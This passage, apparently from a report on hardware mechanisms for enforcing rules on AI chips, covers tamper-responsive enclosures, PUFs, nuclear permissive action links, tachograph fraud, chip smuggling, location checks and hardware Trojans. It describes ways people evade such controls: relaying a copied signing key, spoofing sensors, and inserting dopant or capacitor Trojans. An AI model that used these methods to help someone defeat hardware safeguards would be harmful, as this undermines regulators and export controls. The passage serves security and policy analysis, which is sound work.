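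The circuit has to keep working when somebody unplugs the machine, so it needs a battery. A 1,000 milliamp-hour battery could power a circuit drawing 20 microamps for 5.7 years. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo that called for prototypes, also considers a circuit that uses power to hold back the self-destruct mechanism, so that losing power triggers self-destruction. An emergency stop also triggers when it loses power, but a technician can repair a broken wire and restart the machine. With the self-destruct circuit, a battery that went flat in a warehouse would destroy a working chip.

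If the enclosure protects a secret, the response is to erase the keys and any confidential data. Petrie and Aarne would also have each accelerator send frequent "all OK" signals, so that inspectors know to investigate one that goes silent. Erasing keys may leave an overt adversary with a chip that still computes, so they describe three ways to destroy the chip itself:

- Capacitors, charged during normal operation, discharge an excessive voltage into the chip. A manufacturer could add these to existing designs.
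- Antifuses are tiny elements that a high voltage permanently connects. A chip that works only with a particular pattern of antifuses stops working when the circuit connects the rest, but its designers have to plan for this from the start.
- Nanothermite, a reactive material on the chip's surface, burns hot enough to destroy it. This is the most experimental of the three.

### Secrets that damage destroys

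A device with a physically unclonable function (PUF) does not have to store a key and erase it before an intruder can read it. It derives the key from small random manufacturing differences, such as variations in the electrical properties of the enclosure's mesh. The device measures the mesh and recalculates the key at every start. If somebody has drilled through the wall, the measurements change, so the device calculates the wrong key and can no longer decrypt its data or sign reports. This works even if the device had no power at the time, so the enclosure needs no battery.

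Measurements are never perfectly repeatable, so the device has to correct small errors. Suppose the mesh yields a string of bits, normal temperature changes alter up to 5 per cent of them, and the device can correct up to 10 per cent. The device can then recover the key on a hot day, even if a hole in the mesh has altered another 4 per cent of the bits. Designers have to make the mesh fine enough that any hole big enough for an attacker to use alters more bits than the device can correct.

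Petrie and Aarne also point out that measuring the mesh and calculating the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in about a millisecond, so a PUF alone may be too slow against someone who attacks a running machine. They add that the key passes through wires and registers inside the device, where an attacker might read it with a probe. Designers can reduce this risk by placing those wires where nobody can reach them without first damaging the mesh.

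A PUF is weaker still as a way to disable a chip. Losing the key matters to an overt adversary only if the key protected something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. Even then, an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware could restore every chip he had opened, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak a copy.

### Four levels of certification

The US government standard FIPS 140-3 ranks cryptographic modules, which are devices that store and use keys. Its requirements for physical protection become stricter at each level.

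| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases secrets when somebody opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, with immediate erasure, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, but little is public about their defences, so outsiders can hardly judge how well they would withstand an attack by a state.

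In the best-known attack on an older IBM coprocessor, the 4758, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed in 2001 that an insider could extract keys by using commands the device accepted to exploit a flaw in its key-handling software. The attack didn't trigger the enclosure's tamper response because it involved no physical tampering.

The standard also has a narrower purpose than premise 5. A module can reach level 4 by erasing its secrets, and the standard does not test whether an AI chip in the same box would still run. A regulator who wanted to stop an overt adversary from using the chip would need a separate test.

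### Locks on nuclear weapons

The permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, is the clearest attempt to make a rule hold against people who possess the machine. The main account of its early history is *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), by a former engineer at the laboratory that developed the locks. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, has released it with parts blacked out. Stevens did not work on the first PALs and relied on documents and conversations with people who did.

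In December 1960, members of the US Congress visited bases in Europe and criticised the arrangements for keeping weapons assigned to allied forces in American custody. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for all US nuclear weapons deployed in support of NATO. According to Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the original worry was that allies would use the weapons, though the locks also guard against enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops. The generals had resisted PALs, but they accepted them because locked weapons could be placed closer to the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

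A short code is enough if the lock limits the number of tries. An early model used a four-digit code, so a thief who could try one every ten seconds could try all 10,000 within 28 hours. If the lock allowed only five tries (an assumed number), his chance of guessing the code would be one in 2,000. Bellovin reports that recent codes have six or 12 digits and that a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes. With 12 digits and five tries, the chance falls to one in 200 billion.

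Kennedy also ordered the laboratories to develop mechanisms that would make a weapon destroy itself if somebody tried to bypass the PAL, its coded lock. Stevens reports that the laboratory had completed this advanced work by the end of 1965 and then shelved it because it had no customer. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, lists two later protections besides the coded lock. Command disablement lets somebody deliberately disable critical parts of a warhead, while active protection may detect tampering and disable them automatically.

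The manual claims only that PALs "delay" unauthorised people from achieving a nuclear detonation. Stevens likewise defines disablement as making parts inoperable for a period of time against a specific threat, and treats the subject as what happens after guards and fences have failed. A lock that holds long enough gives soldiers time to recover the weapon, but no one would be coming to recover an AI chip from its owner's data centre.

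Public accounts of how a modern PAL works inside are mostly inference. Bellovin, a computer scientist without access to classified material, says he knows nothing definite about it. His slides present possible designs as hypotheses, including one that encrypts the weapon's own control information. He also writes that people could bypass early PALs with difficulty, but that bypassing the newest type does not appear possible. His judgement about the newest type rests on public sources, and anyone who knew it was wrong would probably not be free to say so.

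Bellovin quotes an unnamed weapons designer who wanted bypassing a permissive action link (PAL) to be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". This suggests that a sensible aim is to make bypassing the lock about as hard as rebuilding the weapon. A lock can hardly do better, since a thief would still have the nuclear material to rebuild it with.

Two of the design criteria that Bellovin infers for the weapon's lock also apply to other machines. First, the lock should interrupt a path that every use of the weapon has to take, as premise 4 requires. Second, the vital secret should not be inside the lock, so that somebody who takes the lock apart cannot learn the code. A chip that signs attestation reports cannot meet the second criterion, because it must contain the private key it signs them with.

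Stevens also describes how the laboratory tested its first PAL switch, which was noisy enough that its designers feared the sound might reveal the code. Staff at the National Security Agency, the US code-breaking service, tried for about two weeks to pick a prototype and failed. Then John Kane, an engineer in the same division as the switch's inventor, found a way to pick it. Stevens concludes that a tester's deep knowledge of the technology may matter more than independence from the designers. This is a reason not to trust a device just because a respected outside body failed to break it in two weeks.

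Secrecy about the design offered limited protection. According to Bellovin, some early PALs carried false markings to mislead people without the manual, but Stevens found that military manuals described the weapons' circuits in extreme detail.

Even a good lock protects only the weapons that have it, and only if its code is secret. Bellovin's slides note that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, and that half of all PALs were mechanical combination locks in 1981. They also repeat the well-known story that the launch code for missiles in the United States was 00000000. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004), a mailing list message, points out that this story confuses PALs with separate use control systems. In either case, no enclosure can make up for an easily guessed code. Sandia Lab News describes the equipment the armed forces now use to change and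 keep track of PAL codes.

### The cost of a false alarm

A government with a weapons factory can tolerate a nuclear weapon that disables itself by mistake, but for the owner of a data centre such mistakes are a running cost. If each of 100,000 accelerators has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of destroying itself in a false alarm, the owner loses about 100 a year, or $3 million at an assumed $30,000 each. Over five years, the loss is 0.5 per cent of what the accelerators cost, which is within the 1 to 2 per cent that Petrie and Aarne think owners would normally accept. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent a year, the five-year loss would be about 5 per cent, their rough limit for a scheme that regulations require.

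Putting 72 accelerators in one enclosure does not change the average loss if each enclosure has the same 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate. The owner would have one or two false alarms a year instead of 100, but each would destroy about $2.2 million of hardware. In practice, a larger enclosure has more mesh and sensors, so its false-alarm rate would probably be higher.

False alarms also give a covert adversary an excuse. If they average 100 a year, chance will often produce 90 or 110, so a regulator would learn little from a year with 115. The owner could ruin 15 accelerators while practising how to open them and report each loss as a false alarm. To prevent this, the regulator could insist on examining every accelerator that destroys itself.

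A milder response reduces the cost. If the enclosure only erased the chip's keys, and the manufacturer could inspect and re-certify the accelerator for $500, then 100 false alarms a year would cost $50,000. Erasing the keys may be enough to protect a secret or to stop a chip from signing false reports, but it does not stop an overt adversary from using a chip that works without them.

### Heat and repairs

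Cryptographic modules are easier to enclose than AI chips because they use much less power. Nvidia's B200 can give off 1,200 watts, which has to pass through the enclosure or leave it in some other way. For a flat layer between the chip and its cooler, the difference in temperature between the two sides is

*ΔT = P × t / (k × A)*

where *P* is the power, *t* the thickness, *k* the material's thermal conductivity and *A* the area. Plastic film, a common base for a flexible mesh, has a conductivity of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. A layer 0.1 mm thick over 16 square centimetres would add 375 degrees, so the chip would overheat almost at once. A ceramic such as aluminium nitride conducts heat several hundred times better and would add less than half a degree, but it is more brittle and the maker would have to build the tracks into it.

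The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure too. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal-coated foam. The foam would leave no straight path for a tool, and a radio sensor would monitor its shape. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer heat to a second loop outside.

Repairs are harder to reconcile with security, because a technician who replaces a failed part does much the same things as an attacker. Ideally nobody would open the enclosure after the factory closed it. If 5 per cent of accelerators failed each year (an assumed rate), an enclosure with one accelerator would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through the year without a failure. For one with 72, the chance is

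*0.95⁷² ≈ 0.025*

or 2.5 per cent. The maker could include spare accelerators, but after four years only about 81 per cent would still work, so it would need 17 spares for an even chance of having 72 left. That is nearly a quarter more hardware. Petrie and Aarne add that spares suit systems in which every accelerator connects to a central switch. In a grid like the one Google uses for its own AI chips, a single failure disrupts the routes between the others.

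Small enclosures avoid most of this waste and leave an attacker less surface to search for flaws. Large ones are quicker to design because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip. Putting a protected chip inside a protected box would force an attacker to defeat two different defenses. Petrie and Aarne expect tampering with the chip itself to require advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale.

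### Practising on spare units

Unlike a thief with one stolen nuclear weapon, the owner of 10,000 AI chips has spares to practise on, so a responsive enclosure is much weaker than its success against a first attempt suggests. If the owner ruins 20 accelerators while learning to open the rest, the loss is $600,000, or 0.2 per cent of the fleet's $300 million cost. The owner also learns from each failure which sensor reacted and how quickly, and may learn nearly as much from an empty enclosure bought from a scrapyard for a few dollars.

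Designers can make this practice less useful by varying the enclosures. If the factory routes the mesh differently in each one, an attacker cannot reuse a drilling position. A PUF also gives every unit its own key. But the materials and types of sensor will usually be the same throughout a product line, so much of what the attacker learns will still apply.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it difficult to estimate the cost of opening each further device once the method is known. By the earlier formula *D + N × c*, that cost, *c*, matters most for a rule about large-scale computing. Opening 10,000 enclosures would cost $1 million on top of the research if *c* is $100, and $100 million if *c* is $10,000. The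 higher figure is a third of the price of the chips, and the work would need so many staff that it would be hard to keep secret.

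## Replacing the part that holds the rule

Premise 6 of the argument for hardcoding is that nobody can replace the part that holds the rule. An enclosure doesn't guarantee this, because the owner may be able to unplug the whole box without opening it. Suppose the delivery robot's electrical limiter is on a plug-in board. The owner can still have food delivered at 12 mph while leaving the limiter intact. He can take the board out and wire the motor straight to its power supply. If the robot won't start without a board, he can plug in an imitation that sends the same signals but never cuts the power. Or he can leave the robot in the depot and make the deliveries with an imported robot that never had a limiter.

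A part is easiest to remove when the machine doesn't need it, and a server computes just as well without a tracking device. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* relays a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that US authorities hid trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. People in the trade told Reuters they had seen pictures of someone removing trackers, some as large as smartphones, from servers.

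### Binding a part to a machine

Binding means designing a machine so that it refuses to work without a particular part. The usual method is challenge and response. The robot's motor drive could check for its limiter board like this:

1. The drive sends the board a random number.
2. The board combines the number with a secret key and returns the result, for example *hash(key, random number)*.
3. The drive does the same calculation and enables the motor only if the results match.

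As in attestation, the random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. A guess at a 128-bit answer has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right. The drive should repeat the check every second or so, since an owner could otherwise start the robot with the genuine board and then swap it.

The method fails if somebody copies the key. A key shared by the whole fleet would be as risky as the Secret network's master key, so each board should have its own key, and each drive should accept only the board the factory paired with it.

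It also fails if the drive stops asking. The question is a few lines of the drive's firmware, and somebody who can replace that firmware can delete them, however well the board protects its key. The designer can make this harder by having the board supply something the drive needs instead of a yes or no. Many electric motors turn only if the drive knows the angle of the rotor, so that it can switch its transistors at the right moments. If the angle sensor were on the limiter board, and the board stopped sending angles above 8 mph, deleting the question would achieve nothing. (A determined attacker could write firmware that estimates the angle from the motor's own voltages, as some drives already do, but that is a good deal more work than deleting a few lines.)

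A genuine board can pass every check while measuring the wrong thing. If the owner moves its wheel sensor to a small, slow-turning motor, the board will answer every challenge correctly and never cut the power.

### Truck tachographs

Tachographs in European trucks have provided decades of evidence on this point. A tachograph records a truck's speed and its driver's working hours, which the law limits because tired drivers cause crashes. It also sends speed data to the truck's speed limiter. Drivers and haulage companies can earn more by breaking the rules, and they have unsupervised access to the truck for days at a time.

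The earliest tachographs took their reading from a rotating cable. Later ones used a sensor in the gearbox that sends electrical pulses along a wire, which is easier to interrupt than a turning cable. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, studied the system for the British government in 1998. According to the trade magazine Commercial Motor, he found that this change led to a tenfold rise in convictions for tampering with the power and pulses that reach the recorder. The number of convictions also depends on how hard the police look for tampering.

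Most cheating needed no tampering. In a survey of 1,060 convictions from before digital tachographs, about 70 per cent of the offences exploited weak procedures. About 20 per cent involved the supply, 6 per cent the instrument itself, and under 1 per cent a hidden electronic device, although officials believed such devices were much more common. In a typical fraud, one driver set out from Dundee and another from Southampton, about ten hours apart by road. They met halfway, exchanged trucks, put in fresh paper charts and drove home. Both tachographs worked correctly, but each driver had driven for about ten hours and showed inspectors a chart for only half of that time.

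The European Union planned to replace the paper charts with smart cards. Anderson predicted in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* that the new system would be extremely vulnerable to mass forgery of the cards and to manipulation as a whole. Digital tachographs became compulsory in new vehicles in 2006. But drivers had little need to forge cards, because they could borrow one from a friend or get a second one in another country.

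The digital system binds the sensor to the recorder. A new recorder accepts a secret key from the first gearbox sensor that sends one, and from then on accepts signals only from that sensor. The sensor encrypts its pulses, so a device on the cable can no longer drop some of them unnoticed. According to Commercial Motor, the recorder also logs attempts to interfere.

Fraudsters began falsifying the sensor's input, which let them cheat without copying a key or altering the recorder. Commercial Motor described a driver who put a powerful magnet on his digital sensor so that the tachograph showed him at rest. A court in Rochdale fined him £200. Others bought a box that imitates a gearbox. The genuine sensor sits inside it and encrypts its readings of the false motion the box produces.

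In 2009 the EU told its member states to check for such devices, and from 2012 new vehicles needed a second source of motion data. Trucks first registered since June 2019 also record their satellite position at the start and end of each trip and every three hours. These extra records make cheating harder because any false data have to be consistent with each other. If the tachograph shows a truck parked all morning but its recorded positions are 300 km apart, an inspector can tell without further proof that something is wrong.

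A change in the law may have done as much as any of this. British officers used to send drivers to court for offences found in the drivers' records, and foreign drivers often failed to appear. In 2018 Britain allowed officers to fine these drivers on the spot, and the number of fines rose nearly tenfold.

### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and this rule has drawn more determined evasion than any other rule for AI chips. To check that a chip is still where its buyer said it would be, inspectors have largely relied on serial numbers on stickers, which tie the number to the chip only very weakly.

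In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China (Broadband Breakfast, *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China*, 2026). According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 (The Vanguard USA, *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*).

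Prosecutors allege that the conspirators filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors, and did so again before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. The indictment describes a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and a second man using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and reattach them, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Surveillance cameras filmed the two men doing this, eWeek reports in *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

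The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The charges against the other two remain allegations. Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is set for trial on 2 November 2026, and sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which denies knowing about the scheme.

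If the allegations are true, an inspector could have exposed the replicas by switching on a few servers and sending each a random number to sign, which an empty shell could not do. Even if half the servers had been genuine, a random sample of ten would have missed the replicas only about one time in 1,000. But this check would not prevent someone from shipping genuine servers to China after the inspection.

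The scale of smuggling is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had taken computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to China by the end of 2025. Nvidia puts the diversion found in recent court cases at under half of one per cent, which excludes any the authorities did not find.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

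A regulator can check a chip's location from a distance by timing its answers. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its built-in key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives after a time *t*, the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

*d = c × t / 2*

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The division by two is there because the signal goes both ways. An answer within 1 millisecond puts the chip less than 150 km away.

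Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a landmark there gets an answer from one in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 km of the landmark, which rules out Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. If the answer takes 20 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 km and the chip could be in Hong Kong. The owner can delay an answer, but this only makes the chip look farther away than it is, so it can't make a chip in Hong Kong appear to be in Singapore. A regulator may well also question why a chip that is supposed to be nearby takes so long to answer.

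Real signals take longer than the formula assumes, because light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and cables rarely run straight, so the limit is safe but loose. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip has to lie inside all of their circles. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this test to disprove false claims about where a rented chip is. The landmarks' locations need checking too. Of 169 measuring stations that responded, one reported a time of under a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its registered location, because the operator had registered the wrong place.

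Other ways of finding a chip are easier to fool. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) ranks signal timing above radio tags, network addresses and the device's own report of its satellite position. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at network addresses registered in China. Lava cautioned that somebody could have routed the traffic through China from hardware elsewhere, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*.

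Timing needs no new hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could add it with a firmware update. A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check. Nvidia already has software that does something similar. It was optional at first, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. About a year later, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install it, as CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* reported in December 2026.

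### What location checks cost and miss

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five kinds of check: in-person inspection, inspection by mail, inspection by video, inventory software, and methods that locate the chip electronically. Feldgoise explains the results in an interview, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). A useful check has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and the researchers found that only in-person inspection and signal timing currently meet all four criteria.

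They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Inspection in person did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any of them. All the scenarios come from one model, so their number is not evidence in itself, but the result is easy to believe. If an inspector's trip costs $5,000 and covers 200 chips, each check costs $25. Three landmarks that cost $10,000 a year each and check 100,000 chips every week bring the cost below a cent. (These prices are only illustrations.)

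Feldgoise also says that timing has serious limitations. One difficulty is that a chip cannot respond if it is switched off, broken, in storage or behind a faulty network connection. If 3 per cent of 100,000 exported chips stop responding each year for innocent reasons, a smuggler's 300 chips are hidden among 3,000 others. The CSET researchers would therefore keep physical inspection for following up suspicious cases. An expiring licence like the one Petrie proposed would put more pressure on the owner, because a chip that stopped responding would soon stop working.

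*5G CATS* (2026) points out that most location schemes only report a chip's position and leave enforcement to the exporter, the regulator or an inspector. Its own design adds a separate chip that can act against a device in the wrong place. Premise 6 then applies again, since smugglers would have a reason to remove the extra chip unless the AI chip needed it to run.

A chip can also serve a forbidden user without moving. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a chip in Singapore that could be running ordinary services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Signal timing can't distinguish between these uses. Nvidia now imposes location tracking on some of its customers, so the article goes too far in calling it infeasible at scale. But a company can still defeat the rule's purpose while every instrument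 gives a true reading, as the drivers who exchanged trucks halfway did.

The most technical weakness is that an owner could extract the chip's signing key. Timing shows how far away the answering device is, and the signature is supposed to show that the device is the right chip. An owner with the key can put it in a cheap computer in Singapore, which will answer promptly while the real chip runs in China.

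### Telling identical chips apart

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) try to do without a stored key. Like the physically unclonable functions in some enclosures, their method uses small manufacturing differences, but it reads them from an ordinary AI chip with software alone.

The chip's many processing units race to read a shared counter and add 1 to it. The order in which they succeed varies slightly from chip to chip, and over many rounds these orders form a fingerprint. To prevent replay, each test starts from a random number, the seed, which changes the timing and so the fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. A landmark would later send the chip one of these seeds and compare the resulting fingerprint with the record.

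Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 per cent. Because they tested so few chips, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, or 150 chips in a fleet of 10,000. They also don't know yet whether a fingerprint survives years of use, transport or hot weather.

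The differences between the chips are unsurprising, since *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2026) uses similar differences between graphics chips to recognise people's devices through their web browsers. Whether the fingerprint can also prove a location is much less certain, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made the chip run 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel through fibre to a place 2,900 km away and back. The owner could therefore move the chip from Singapore to Hong Kong without its answer arriving late. Tee and Happel acknowledge the problem of faster answers in general terms, and it seems to be the most serious one for their prototype. Timing a quick signed reply separately would not help, since a decoy with a copied key could send the reply while the real chip produced the fingerprint abroad.

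Making the record would also take the manufacturer about an hour and 40 minutes per chip, assuming one fresh seed a week for five years (260 seeds) and eight runs per seed. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprint tests, so that an owner who learned to fake the known ones could still be caught by a new one.

### Who may fit a new part

A machine that rejects an imitation limiter also rejects a legitimate replacement, unless someone with authority approves it. Phone makers have used the same technique, known as parts pairing, on components such as screens and batteries, and independent repairers object that it shuts them out. If 3 per cent of the limiter boards in a fleet of 10,000 robots failed each year, 300 robots a year would stand idle until the maker's technician arrived. If the maker went out of business, the failure of a $20 board would leave an otherwise working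 robot permanently unusable.

The tachograph system deals with this by giving approved garages a special card, which mechanics use to replace the gearbox sensor paired with a recorder. The recorder logs the change permanently. But a mechanic can also use the card to destroy evidence, because setting a recorder's clock back by two days makes the entries for those days unreadable. British mechanics have to pass a criminal records check to get a card, yet some garages have still helped drivers cheat.

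The robot's maker could let any mechanic fit a genuine new limiter but have the drive keep a permanent count of replacements, which a county inspector could read. A robot on its fifth limiter in a year would deserve a closer look. The maker also has no safety reason to bind the tyres, lid or lights. If only the maker can replace a broken headlamp, the owner has a new motive to defeat the binding altogether, and may disable the speed limit in the process.

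## Substitution before delivery

The owner of a delivery robot has to open it to remove its speed limiter. But an employee at the factory that makes the limiter, or at the warehouse that stores it, could swap or alter it before the robot is built. Premise 7 of the argument for hardcoding is that the delivered part matches the design.

Suppose the maker replaces the limiter's comparator and resistor with a small custom chip that counts the wheel's pulses and cuts the motor's power above 8 mph. Engineers describe in code what the chip should do, often adding ready-made circuit blocks from other companies. Software turns this description into a network of logic gates, then into a layout, a detailed drawing of every layer of the chip. A factory called a foundry prints the layout onto silicon by shining light through masks, which work like stencils. Other companies package the chips, sell them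 and solder them onto circuit boards.

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), a paper on malicious changes to chips, points out that a rogue engineer could attack a chip at any step of its design. The stages after design offer further opportunities.

| Stage | Who does the work | What somebody could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer and suppliers of circuit blocks | Add a secret command that switches the limit off |
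| Layout | The designer or a contractor | Add or exchange logic gates in the drawing |
| Masks and fabrication | The foundry | Alter the drawing, the masks or the silicon itself |
| Packaging | A packaging company | Put a different chip in the same case |
| Assembly | An electronics factory | Fit a wrong part, add one or leave one out |
| Shipping and sale | Carriers and distributors | Exchange the goods, or open the box and alter them |

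A few companies design and fabricate most AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* names Nvidia for design and TSMC for fabrication. A regulator therefore has few factories to watch, but a single compromised foundry could affect most of the world's advanced AI chips.

### Fakes, diversions and interceptions

Counterfeiters want money and usually don't care about the rule. They may take an old chip from scrapped equipment, print a new label on it and sell it as a better one. A counterfeit limiter chip might pass the maker's test and then fail in its first hot summer. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, cite VisionTech, a chip broker charged in 2010 with selling fake chips. Many were destined for critical systems, including the brakes of high-speed trains and the radar tracking of F-16 fighters.

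Diversion means stealing genuine AI chips before the factory fits the component that enforces the rule. The chips have no alterations that a microscope could reveal, and they never reach the data centre where an inspector might look for them. If 3 per cent of 100,000 chips normally fail their tests and are scrapped, a thief who records another 500 good chips as failures raises the scrap rate only to 3.5 per cent. The regulator could require the factory to hand over every scrapped chip for counting. Petrie and Aarne expect diversion to be harder if the guarantee processor is part of the AI chip itself, because the same mask then prints both. They warn that parts added after manufacture may need extra supply-chain security.

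An interceptor can alter a genuine, correctly made product on its way to the customer. In 2014 journalists published a leaked document in which the US National Security Agency described intercepting network equipment in transit, installing implants and sending it on.

The best-documented recent case of substituted goods is the pagers that exploded in Lebanon on 17 September 2024. Hezbollah had issued them to its members, and thousands exploded almost simultaneously, killing at least 12 people, including two children, and injuring more than 2,700. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Israel's prime minister acknowledged the operation that November. The pagers were branded Gold Apollo, after a Taiwanese company, which said a Budapest firm had made them under licence. Press investigations concluded that Israeli intelligence had arranged for them to be built with explosives inside the battery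 packs, so nobody had to intercept a shipment.

The pagers had worked normally for months, so testing whether they received messages would not have revealed the explosives. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had also put them through airport security scanners without finding anything suspicious. The explosives were in the whole consignment, so any random sample would have included an altered pager, but the inspectors still had to recognise the alteration.

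A better-known story about computers has much weaker support. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards made for Super Micro, and that Apple and Amazon were among the companies affected. All three companies denied it in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further article in 2021. Such an implant is technically possible, but eight years later nobody has publicly produced a board containing one, even though the story described servers at nearly 30 companies, which would have left investigators many boards to examine.

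### A Trojan without extra parts

A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. Becker and colleagues knew of none outside research when they presented *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013). This is weak evidence that none existed, because a successful Trojan goes undetected.

The Trojan designed by Becker and colleagues adds nothing to the chip. Foundries treat silicon with small amounts of impurities called dopants, and a transistor works as a switch because of how the foundry arranges two kinds of dopant. In an inverter, one of the simplest logic gates, one transistor connects the output to the power supply when the input is 0, and another connects it to ground when the input is 1. Using the wrong dopant in a few places turns the first transistor into a permanent connection and cuts off the second, so the output is always 1. The wires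 and the visible shapes of the transistors stay the same, so an inspector who compares photographs of the chip with the layout sees no difference.

If somebody did this to the gate that switches the robot's motor off, the maker would notice as soon as a technician ran the wheel at 9 mph. Becker and colleagues therefore looked for a target where tests would miss the change. They chose a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which programs use to make secret keys. It encrypts a counter *c* under a key *K*, both of them random 128-bit numbers:

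*output = AES(K, c)*

The Trojan fixes all the bits of *K* and 96 bits of *c*, which leaves 32 random bits. This reduces the number of possible outputs from 3.4 × 10³⁸ to about 4.3 billion, and a computer testing a billion a second could try them all in about four seconds. The outputs still pass the usual statistical tests because they are produced with AES, a standard encryption method, and good encryption makes even a simple series of numbers look random.

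The design also has a built-in self-test, which feeds in a known input and condenses 512 bits of the result into a short checksum. Different results can have the same checksum, so the attacker can choose the fixed bits to produce the expected checksum. According to Becker and colleagues, this is the circuit's only functional test, for security reasons. Access for more thorough testing could also help somebody read out the circuit's secrets. A robot with such a chip would keep to 8 mph, but if the chip had generated the keys that protect the robot's firmware or sign its reports, an attacker could guess them.

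Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, disproved one of the assumptions behind this work by using an electron microscope to tell the dopants apart in a chip built on the same principle. An inspector can therefore find a dopant Trojan, but must photograph a layer that needs up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring.

### A Trojan in one extra gate

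Yang and colleagues took the opposite approach. Their Trojan, A2, adds a component that could be seen under a microscope, but it avoids detection in tests by doing nothing until someone deliberately triggers it.

Earlier Trojans often waited for a rare event to happen a certain number of times, which took a digital counter made of many gates. A2 does the counting with a capacitor, which stores electric charge. The attacker connects it to a wire that ordinary programs seldom switch. Each time the wire switches, a small capacitor shares its charge with the main one and raises its voltage by

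*ΔV = C₁ × (V − V₀) / (C₁ + C₂)*

where *C₁* and *C₂* are the sizes of the small and main capacitors, *V* is the supply voltage and *V₀* is the main capacitor's voltage beforehand. If the small capacitor makes up a tenth of the total, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Ignoring leakage, the voltage passes half the supply voltage at the seventh step. If the wire then stays idle, the charge leaks away within a few microseconds and the count starts again from zero.

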